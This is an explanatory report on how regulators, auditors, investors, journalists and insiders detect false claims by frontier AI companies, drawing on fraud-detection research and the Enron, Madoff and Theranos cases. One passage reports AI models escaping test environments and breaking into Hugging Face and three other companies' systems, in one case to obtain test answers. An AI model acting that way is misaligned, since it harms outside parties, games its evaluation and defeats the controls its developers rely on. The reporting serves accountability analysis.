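# How well regulators, investors, auditors and the press detect misrepresentation by frontier AI companies

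## Who checks what AI companies say about themselves?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. They publish revenue figures, accounts of who controls them and reports on the safety of their models. Investors, businesses and legislators rely on these claims when they decide whether to buy shares, build products on a model or pass new laws. The companies hold most of the evidence that could confirm or refute the claims. Auditors, regulators, investors, independent testers, reporters and employees each see part of it.

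One reason for outsiders to check AI companies' claims is that the companies may have an incentive to hide harm. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) compares AI developers' incentives with those of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that their products did harm. The other reason is that even an honest developer can be wrong about its own model, because nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough to predict everything they will do.

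The claims concern finances, safety or governance. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI answered critics by saying that its annualised revenue had risen by 70% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Annualised or "run-rate" revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month times twelve. A company that took in $3 billion last month can report $36 billion without having earned that much in any year. Some of the critics Kitson mentions had called OpenAI's annualised figures ambiguous, which is different from calling them false.

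Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. Testing this safety claim means finding out who holds the access and what they can open with it. The same article contains a claim about governance at OpenAI, which combines a nonprofit with a for-profit business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had put up with this complicated structure because it must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders. An outsider could test that only by learning what happened when the mission and the business conflicted, and board minutes are private.

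### What counts as misrepresentation

Misrepresentation is a false statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, on a matter that would affect someone's decision. It can be unintentional, as when a company misstates its revenue because of a spreadsheet error. Fraud also requires that someone knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was.

American law, which governs most of these companies, has several overlapping categories of misrepresentation. One is the material misstatement, a false statement about a fact that matters. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Overstating annual revenue by a fifth would easily meet this test, but giving the wrong opening date for an office would not.

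A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, a company might report that its new model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge without disclosing that the model failed two earlier runs of the same test. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the false-statements part of the main federal anti-fraud rule for securities covers half-truths but not pure silence, even where the company had a duty to speak. Documents for a public share offering carry a stricter standard, under which leaving out a required fact is enough for liability.

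Consumer law protects people who own no shares. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices. It considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that would affect what the consumer does. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Most states have similar statutes. If a chatbot's sign-up page promised never to train on users' conversations and the company trained on them anyway, these laws would apply even if investors didn't care.

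None of this applies to vague praise. Lawyers call it puffery, and courts reason that no sensible person relies on a statement too vague to be proven false. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court took that view of an insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance. A more specific statement, such as "we test every model for six weeks before release," is a factual claim, whereas "we take safety seriously" is probably puffery. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by being vague, and anyone who wants to hold it to account needs it to make specific claims.

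Forecasts and promises are harder to judge because they can fail without having been misrepresentations. Kitson reported that OpenAI forecasts its revenue will rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If it earns half of that in 2027, the forecast will have been wrong, but it will have been a misrepresentation only if executives did not believe it when they made it or backed it with false information. Likewise, Anthropic's pledge to evaluators would be a misrepresentation if the company had never intended to keep it or went on advertising it after dropping it, but not if the company merely failed to deliver on time.

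### The overseers

A gatekeeper is an outside party, such as an auditor, underwriter or regulator, that can withhold an approval others rely on. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public needs an auditor's report on its accounts. It must also file a registration statement, or S-1, which describes the business to buyers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, must let the statement take effect. Journalists and employees have no approval to withhold and can only tell others what they know. The table describes American practice except where it names another jurisdiction.

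| Overseer | What it can see | Can it compel documents? | Who pays it | What it can do with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | Ledgers, contracts, bank records, managers' explanations | No, but they can refuse to sign without them | The company under audit | Press for a correction, withhold a clean opinion, resign |
| SEC | Filings, confidential drafts, tips; internal records once it investigates | Yes, by subpoena | Congress, which recovers the cost through fees on securities trades | Hold up an offering, sue for penalties, refer a case to criminal prosecutors |
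| State attorneys general (a state's chief legal officers) | Consumer complaints; internal records once they investigate; in some states, charities' reports | Yes, by subpoena or a similar demand | State taxpayers | Sue, seek penalties, settle on conditions |
| AI regulators | Safety documents and incident reports that the law requires | Depends on the law; the European Union's AI Office can | Mostly taxpayers | Depends on the law; fines in the European Union |
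| Investors | Public filings; in a private company, what managers agree to show | Rarely, and mostly through a lawsuit | Themselves or their clients | Refuse to invest, sell, vote, sue |
| Outside safety evaluators | Released models; more where the developer grants access | Generally no | Grants, governments or the developer | Tell the developer; publish if the terms allow |
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews, court files, public records | No | Readers, advertisers, owners | Publish |
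| Insiders | Whatever their jobs show them | No | The company | Tell the board, an authority or the press |

Auditors and employees have the best everyday view of an AI company, but they are paid by the company they would have to expose. Overseers who can issue subpoenas usually start outside the company and need some reason to open an investigation.

A gatekeeper's approval also covers less than it appears to. SEC staff read a registration statement for gaps and contradictions and send the company questions, but they do not check the figures against the company's books. Federal law forbids companies from telling buyers that the SEC has found their statements true.

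AI companies' safety claims are not subject to anything close to a financial audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains or corporate financial statements. They wrote that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who give more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the work's timing, scope and publication. As a remedy, the group proposes frontier AI auditing, in which a third party uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. Several of its members work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. They also have direct experience of the access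 contracts, which makes their description of current practice more credible than their forecast of what auditing would achieve.

### What an overseer needs

To do something about a false claim, an overseer needs access to the evidence, the competence to understand it, an incentive to look hard and report honestly, and the power to act on what it finds.

Most of this follows the framework of Anderljung and colleagues, who listed six requirements for outside scrutiny of AI models: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Expertise and resources together make up competence, while independence and a searching attitude depend largely on incentives. Proportionality concerns how much scrutiny a model deserves, so it does not help distinguish a good overseer from a bad one. They address power to act only briefly, in a point about who may receive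 an evaluator's results, but it matters a great deal for false claims because a company can ignore a correct finding if nobody can make it respond.

In practice, checking a company's claims first requires access, and whoever grants it has what Anderljung and colleagues call "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny. Checkers also need expertise in the subject they are checking. An accountant who can trace a disputed contract through a ledger may not know whether a test of biological-weapons risk was any good. Checkers need time as well, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside testing before release for the models of 2023.

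They assessed incentives by asking who selects the examiner, who pays, who sets the questions and who decides what happens to the results. Their example of bad incentives is Enron, the energy trader whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Its auditors could see the books, but they lacked independence from management and had reasons not to criticise it. A short seller, by contrast, profits when a share price falls, and so has a strong reason to investigate and some reason to exaggerate.

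Detecting a false claim, publicising it, getting the company to correct it and deterring further ones are separate tasks. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may detect a false claim but be unable to publish it. A newspaper may print an allegation that the company denies, and nobody may ever establish whether it is true. A company may replace a figure without announcing it, so people who relied on the old one never learn of the change.

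Deterrence depends on what a company expects to gain and lose from a false claim. Suppose the claim would bring a gain *G*, outsiders have a probability *p* of exposing it, and exposure would cost *F* in penalties and lost business. Considering money alone, the claim is profitable on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. If the gain is $1 billion and the chance of exposure is one in four, exposure has to cost more than $4 billion to make the claim unprofitable. Executives also weigh prison, reputation and conscience, and they can misjudge *p* badly. Still, the formula shows why a few very large penalties deter little if most false claims stay hidden.

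*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an opinion article, argues that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins by AI models that came to light in July 2026 if OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that, some months earlier, a contractor's mistake had left a test environment open to the internet, and its models had used the connection to break into the systems of three other companies.

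That is a little too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, though this doesn't mean the team knew whose models were behind it. The Anthropic case fits the argument better because nobody detected those break-ins when they happened. Both disclosures show that outsiders would have had little chance of contradicting a false statement by the company, though neither shows that the company had made one. The two writers were arguing for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent verifiers of AI companies' safety frameworks, the published rules for which risks a company tests and how it responds to them.

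### Private and listed companies

Outsiders also learn less about a company if the public can't buy its shares. A private company in the United States generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. Its investors receive figures under contract, often on condition that they keep them confidential, and everyone else relies on interviews, announcements and leaks. Lying to investors to sell shares is illegal whether the company is private or public, but far fewer people can compare what a private company says with its records.

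Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a registration statement with audited accounts and a description of its risks. It must then file audited annual reports, file quarterly reports that an auditor reviews less thoroughly, and promptly disclose certain major events. Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone intended it. The company has almost no defence, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to investigate.

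These rules exist for investors, so they cover safety and governance only as far as those affect an investment. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, not the pages about a company's mission or model tests. A listed parent company also does not have to publish separate accounts for every lab it owns. Managers of listed companies have another reason to make things sound good, because they want to support the share price.

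Google's shares have traded since 2004, now under its parent Alphabet, and Meta's since 2012, so both have long published audited accounts, which cover far more than AI. As of December 2026, xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose shares began trading on 12 June. *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (Ruwitch, 2026) described SpaceX as a "rocket and AI company".

Outsiders can now read Anthropic's audited accounts in its S-1, the registration statement for its public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared the statement effective and that the company was selling shares at $83 each. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

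OpenAI is still private. It has confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June, so the agency's staff can question a draft that the public cannot read. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026. On 18 November he repeated only that it would go public at some point, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026). Press reports such as Kitson's on 2 December give the first half of 2027 as the expected date.

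Accounts differ on why OpenAI delayed its listing. Altman said that, given everything happening with AI safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. Kitson attributed the delay to Anthropic's flotation, at a time when OpenAI was struggling to raise private money. That explanation fits the dates poorly, because Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began to trade. Ma recalled a June *New York Times* report that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting, and that the SpaceX offering was a top consideration. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. All of these motives could have played a part, and OpenAI has not had to publish any document that would let outsiders judge how much each mattered.

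## How much corporate deception do outsiders detect, and which outsiders?

Most research on how corporate deception comes to light covers large listed American companies, whose misstatements leave records in lawsuits, corrected accounts and news reports. Economists have used these records to estimate who exposes fraud and what share of all misconduct is ever discovered, known as the detection rate. These are separate questions, because employees could expose more of the known frauds than any other group and still have kept quiet about most of what they saw.

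### Who exposes fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010) covers frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The economists started from securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading statements. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a share price falls sharply, so the economists worried more about counting baseless suits than about missing a big fraud.

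"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" began with 2,171 suits and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. It then excluded suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million (earlier research suggested that companies often pay such sums just to end a weak case) and cases about the conduct of outsiders such as underwriters, which left 230. Finally, it removed 14 cases in which the company had made an optimistic statement but could not have known at the time that things would turn out badly, leaving 216.

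The remaining 216 cases are allegations. Nearly all ended in settlements, and companies that settle almost never admit wrongdoing. Some of the cases may therefore have involved gross negligence or honest mistakes, although the economists call them all frauds for short.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had prompted the exposure, which was not always the person the press later credited. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower. Short sellers rarely announce themselves, so the researchers also looked at trading records. They credited short sellers if bets against a company in the three months before the exposure were more than three standard deviations above their level in the previous year. This rule raised the number of cases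 credited to short sellers from 5 to 22. The rule is generous, because some of those traders may only have guessed that bad news was coming.

The company's own managers or directors revealed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger fines and settlements.

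| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
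| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the overseers with a legal mandate to police company accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Banks and stock exchanges exposed none. Auditors may still prevent many frauds or stop them before they become public, but these data cannot show that.

Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern to access and incentives. Employees and industry regulators often come across fraud while doing other work, whereas short sellers and lawyers have to search for it from outside. At Northeast Utilities, an electricity company, an engineer discovered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. In the economists' statistical model, detectors who lacked inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. The effect faded when the model gave more weight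 to the costliest frauds, perhaps because a big scandal makes a long search worthwhile.

Financial rewards made a larger difference, of 23 percentage points. The clearest evidence comes from healthcare, where companies earn much of their revenue from the government. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the frauds in other industries. The difference remained after the economists adjusted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were. Weak suits made up a smaller share of the total in healthcare than elsewhere, which suggests that the rewards did not encourage baseless accusations. The percentages are rough because employees exposed only 26 frauds in the whole sample.

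Without such a reward, people who expose fraud usually lose more than they gain. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% when another outside party exposed it. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. Among employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

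Journalists who exposed a fraud fared better in their careers. The economists compared 17 of them with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. After three years, 6% of the journalists who had exposed a fraud and 26% of their colleagues had moved to a worse position, while promotions were about equally common in both groups. The people who exposed frauds had all chosen to speak, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse consequences.

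The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, changed auditors' incentives. It had independent directors hire auditors instead of managers, and it restricted the consulting work that audit firms could sell to the companies they audited. Auditors' share of outside detections rose from 6% before the law to 24% after it. The economists could not credit any single reform because too much else changed at the same time, including auditors' fear of lawsuits. The law also protected employees who reported fraud, yet employees' share of detections fell from 18% to 13%.

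### How much stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes unexposed. In 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Enron's accounting scandal late that year ruined Andersen's reputation, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, reporters, short sellers and the clients' own directors all had strong reason to examine these companies' accounts closely. Companies with other auditors attracted less suspicion.

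The economists counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred frauds that were already under way.

The reasoning works like this. Take two groups of 1,000 companies, with 100 frauds in each. Everyone is watching the first group, and all 100 of its frauds come out. The second group gets ordinary attention, and 30 come out. An observer who has no idea how many frauds there were sees only that 10% of the first group and 3% of the second turned out to be fraudulent. But dividing 3% by 10% gives 0.3, which is the share of frauds that ordinary attention uncovers. In general:

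detection rate = rate of fraud found under normal scrutiny ÷ rate of fraud found under intense scrutiny

Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance that normal scrutiny uncovers a fraud, and *D* the chance that intense scrutiny does. The observed share of companies caught is *F* × *d* under normal scrutiny and *F* × *D* under intense scrutiny. If *F* is the same in both groups, dividing the first share by the second gives *d* ÷ *D*. If intense scrutiny uncovers every fraud, *D* equals 1 and the ratio is *d*.

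The real groups contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. One measure of misconduct was whether a company had restated, or corrected, its published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors. The published totals imply that about 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%) had done so. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34.

The other measures gave 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.47 for securities class actions and 0.52 for the SEC's accounting enforcement cases. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which pools the restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, because a suspicious new auditor is most likely to find these kinds of misconduct. This estimate implies that about two in three frauds go undetected in normal times.

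The result holds only if Andersen's clients were not already more fraudulent than other companies. The economists compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the analysis for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. The later test is weak for class actions, because its ratio of 0.63 comes from only 53 cases and is compatible with both no difference and the original 0.47.

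The calculation also assumes that intense scrutiny uncovered every fraud. If it uncovered only 80 of the 100 in the example, the ratio would be 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, which would overstate the share that normal scrutiny detects. Extra vigilance towards all companies after Enron would also raise the estimate. The economists therefore regard their figure as an upper limit on detection.

The true detection rate could also be higher than a third, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting borderline accounts that they would have accepted from any other client. Part of the gap between the groups would then reflect stricter judgement. The estimate from auditor-exposed frauds is fragile, since it comes from just 21 cases and doubles to 0.59 if communications and transport companies are left out. The restatement estimate barely changes in the same test, so it deserves more trust.

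Dividing the rate of known fraud by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.33 gives roughly 10%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The detection rate for class actions themselves, 0.47, would give about 7%. The same method implies that 41% of large companies were misreporting their accounts in some way beyond clerical error, though the economists warn that much of this may have been inconsequential.

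Other methods give very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model by Zakolyukina (2018) that put the detection rate for accounting manipulation at only 6%. "About a third" is best read as a rough figure for one kind of misconduct in one period. Even at a detection rate of one in three, exposure would have to cost a company more than three times what it gained from a lie to make lying unprofitable.

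### Reporters and tips

The media's share of detections depends heavily on what counts as detecting. For *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) searched the archives of nearly 8,000 publications for early signs of frauds that the SEC later acted on. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the press had alleged 75 of the 263 frauds, or 29%, before the company or the SEC announced anything. But most of those articles repeated claims from analysts or lawsuits. Reporters' own analysis featured in just over 10% of the cases, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Dyck and colleagues found a similar share, 13%, when they credited the media only if the article named no other source for the discovery.

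Miller found that articles containing original analysis gave investors new information, whereas repeated allegations did not. He also found that the press favoured companies and frauds that would interest many readers and were cheaper to investigate. Reporters are therefore less likely to expose a complicated fraud at an obscure company. Miller found no evidence for the common suspicion that newspapers go easy on their advertisers, as Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007) reported.

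Organisations discover fraud through tips more often than through audits. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, analysed 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and external audits 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Organisations with a formal reporting channel typically found a fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, but this may be because well-run organisations are more likely to have a channel.

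The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. Auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors, but most of these cases involved people stealing from their employer, and the median loss was $104,000, far too little to distort a large company's accounts. Only 6% of the cases included false financial statements, the category closest to misleading investors, and those took a median of 24 months to discover, twice as long as the typical case. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody discovered and that an examiner chose to submit, so ACFE's figures can't be used to calculate the share of all frauds that are detected.

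### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

All of this research is observational. Auditors who expose fraud lose clients, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the way companies choose and pay auditors changes what the auditors report. The study was a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

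The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest as they were. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee, so a pleasing report earned nothing extra.
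- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The back-checks showed that the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the trial. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit. Faulty instruments would not produce that pattern, because their errors would fall on both sides of the limit.

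Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Duflo and colleagues changed only how the auditors worked, but the plants also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Honest reports gave the regulator evidence it could act on, which probably made cleaning up cheaper for the plants than facing punishment.

The trial changed several rules together, so it cannot separate the effects of random assignment, back-checks and the fixed fee. It does show that changing auditors' incentives can make them report honestly. Sarbanes-Oxley changed those incentives only partly, because independent directors now choose a listed company's auditor but the company still pays.

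### Applying the findings to AI companies

The one-in-three detection rate applies most directly to the financial accounts of listed companies such as Alphabet and Anthropic, where a restatement shows where a company broke written rules. Even for these companies, the figure is dated because it describes oversight before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms took full effect.

Fewer people look for OpenAI's mistakes because it is a private company. Short sellers, analysts, shareholders and law firms exposed 53 of the 152 frauds (35%) in the first study by Dyck and colleagues, and these groups work mainly with traded shares and published accounts. Without them, others would have found some of those frauds, perhaps later, so fewer than 35% would have gone undetected. Still, a private company's false claims are probably more likely to stay hidden.

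Safety claims are harder to study than financial ones because no rulebook defines adequate testing of a model. Accounting rules, by comparison, define when a company may count a contract as this year's revenue. Without such a standard for safety, researchers cannot count the false claims that have been exposed, let alone estimate how many have not. There are also too few frontier AI companies for a comparison like the one between Andersen's clients and those of other auditors.

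Back-checks would work for some safety claims. If a company publishes a model's score on a test, an outsider with access to the same model and test can rerun the test. The result may still depend on how skilfully the tester prompts the model, whereas a pollution sample depends much less on who collects it. Outsiders can't back-check a claim that directors put the company's mission ahead of profit, because there is no measurement to repeat.

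The findings about access and incentives apply better to AI companies because they do not depend on accounting. The access contracts that Brundage and colleagues described resemble the old system in Gujarat, because the company under examination helps to set the terms. A regulator could copy the remedy by assigning evaluators to developers at random and paying the evaluators from a common fund, but few organisations can test the most capable models, so there would be few to choose from. Healthcare's rewards for employees who report fraud would be harder to copy, because the False Claims Act pays only when the government has lost money, and a misleading safety report would not usually cause such a loss.

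Reporters may fill some of these gaps because frontier AI companies are large and well known, and exposing one can build a journalist's reputation. The media exposed 13% of the frauds in the table, but 24% when the frauds are weighted by penalties. However, most of the early stories in Miller's study relied on analysts' reports or lawsuits, and private companies generate fewer of both.

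## Why did auditors, investors and regulators miss major financial frauds?

People who already had evidence of fraud at Enron, Bernard Madoff's investment firm, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX failed to use it. Official inquiries, trials and news reports have documented these failures in unusual detail. Counts of who exposed past frauds do not explain why such failures happened.

### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was one of the largest American companies by revenue when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its accounts hid debts and losses. Banks lent it money through deals disguised as commodity trades, so the loans looked like cash the business had earned. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) gives an estimate of $7 billion to $8 billion for these loans. Enron also made deals with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. These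 deals were supposed to protect it if its investments lost value, but they only kept the losses out of its accounts. Fastow later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud, and a jury convicted former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling in 2006.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in the best position to know, because it had helped design many of the deals. In February 2001, Andersen accountants met to discuss Enron, including Fastow's conflicts of interest. They kept Enron as a client, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year and judging that they could manage the risks, as Fox News (2015) reported. In August, the Enron employee Sherron Watkins took her concerns to someone at Andersen, who wrote in a memo that she "appeared to have some good questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. Andersen's staff agreed to consult the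 firm's lawyer.

Outsiders had grown suspicious of Enron by reading its public filings. The short seller James Chanos began betting against the company in November 2000, after an article in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* questioned whether its profits were real. He noticed that Enron earned little on its capital, its executives were selling a lot of shares, and its accounts were very hard to follow. In March 2001, Bethany McLean of *Fortune* asked whether the shares were overpriced. In May, the research firm Off Wall Street valued the shares at less than half their $60 price and pointed to Enron's dealings with Fastow's partnership.

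Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a financial reason to stay quiet. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it from consulting. According to CFO magazine, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said Enron supplied less than 1% of the firm's fees. That is a reasonable defence of the firm as a whole, but the partners who ran the Enron account had much more to lose than Berardino did.

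The stock analysts at investment banks had a similar problem, because their employers wanted Enron's business. All 15 major analysts who covered Enron recommended its shares on 17 October 2001, and ten still did on 8 November, when Enron announced it would correct more than four years of accounts. A Merrill Lynch memo from 1998 indicated that Enron had threatened to withhold business over a poor rating. The analyst who gave it soon left, and a successor raised it. The analysts who testified to the Senate denied that their banks' interests had influenced them and said Enron had misled them too.

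Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, had no investment banking business to win, but they still rated Enron's debt as safe until four days before the bankruptcy. Analysts at Moody's and Fitch told the committee's staff that they had not fully understood the note in Enron's accounts about the partnerships. Analysts at Standard & Poor's assumed it described deals they already knew about. They had not read Enron's proxy statement, a filing for shareholders that would have told them more, according to the committee's press release, *Report Reveals "Systemic and Catastrophic Failure" of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002).

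The SEC did not review any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. It relied on auditors and directors to catch problems first. The press did more than any official overseer to expose Enron. On 17 October 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed how Fastow's partnerships worked, and the SEC opened a formal investigation two weeks later.

### Madoff

Bernard Madoff owned a respected New York stockbroking firm and managed money for families, charities and investment funds. He reported steady profits from trading shares and options, but the trades were fictitious. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. When he confessed in December 2008, he put the losses at $50 billion, including profits he had invented.

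Madoff's auditor, David Friehling, was the only accountant at his firm. Madoff paid him between $12,000 and $14,500 a month, according to PBS (2009). The SEC (2009) alleged that Friehling did no meaningful audit and never confirmed that the securities existed. It also alleged that he told the accountants' professional body for years that he did no audits, so that nobody would review his work. He pleaded guilty later that year.

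The clearest warnings came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst at a competing firm. He described his investigation at a hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009). He took about five minutes to become suspicious and four hours to work out a mathematical case. A chart of Madoff's returns rose in a nearly straight line, while the market he claimed to trade in went up and down. Madoff also said he used options on a share index to limit his losses, but Markopolos looked up the number of these options in the newspaper and found that Madoff would have needed several times as many as existed.

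Markopolos first took this case to the SEC in May 2000 and sent a second version in 2001. His third, in late 2005, was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. Others complained too. After the collapse, David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, reviewed the agency's handling of Madoff. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and two sceptical articles in 2001.

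The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff, but never checked his trades with an independent third party. This would have been simple, because a central depository keeps records of who owns which American shares. In 1992, SEC staff wanted the depository's records, but they got them from Madoff. Kotz concluded that asking the depository directly would very probably have exposed the scheme that year, when it was far smaller.

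Later SEC teams came even closer to uncovering Madoff's fraud. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices were examining him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but did not send it, because the data would have taken too long to review. The other asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades, which replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. A manager saw the reply and did nothing. Investigators following up Markopolos's 2005 complaint then learned that Madoff had held no options on a day they asked about, and they also took no further steps.

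Markopolos believed that the SEC employed too many lawyers and too few people with market experience, that its Boston and New York offices were rivals, and that it was afraid of powerful firms. Kotz's findings support the criticism of the SEC's expertise. He described its teams as relatively inexperienced and confused about basic parts of Madoff's business. He found no evidence that staff had improper ties to Madoff or that senior officials had interfered. This counts against outright corruption, but staff may still have deferred to Madoff because he was famous.

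None of the overseers exposed Madoff. During the 2008 financial crisis, his clients asked to withdraw more money than he had, and he confessed to his sons, who reported him.

### Theranos

Theranos, a private company, claimed that it could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, but its device could perform only a few tests, and the company ran most patients' samples on other companies' machines. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Theranos raised more than $700 million through false claims. The SEC alleged in its complaint that Theranos told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when it earned little more than $100,000. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the charges. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but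 acquitted her on the charges about patients.

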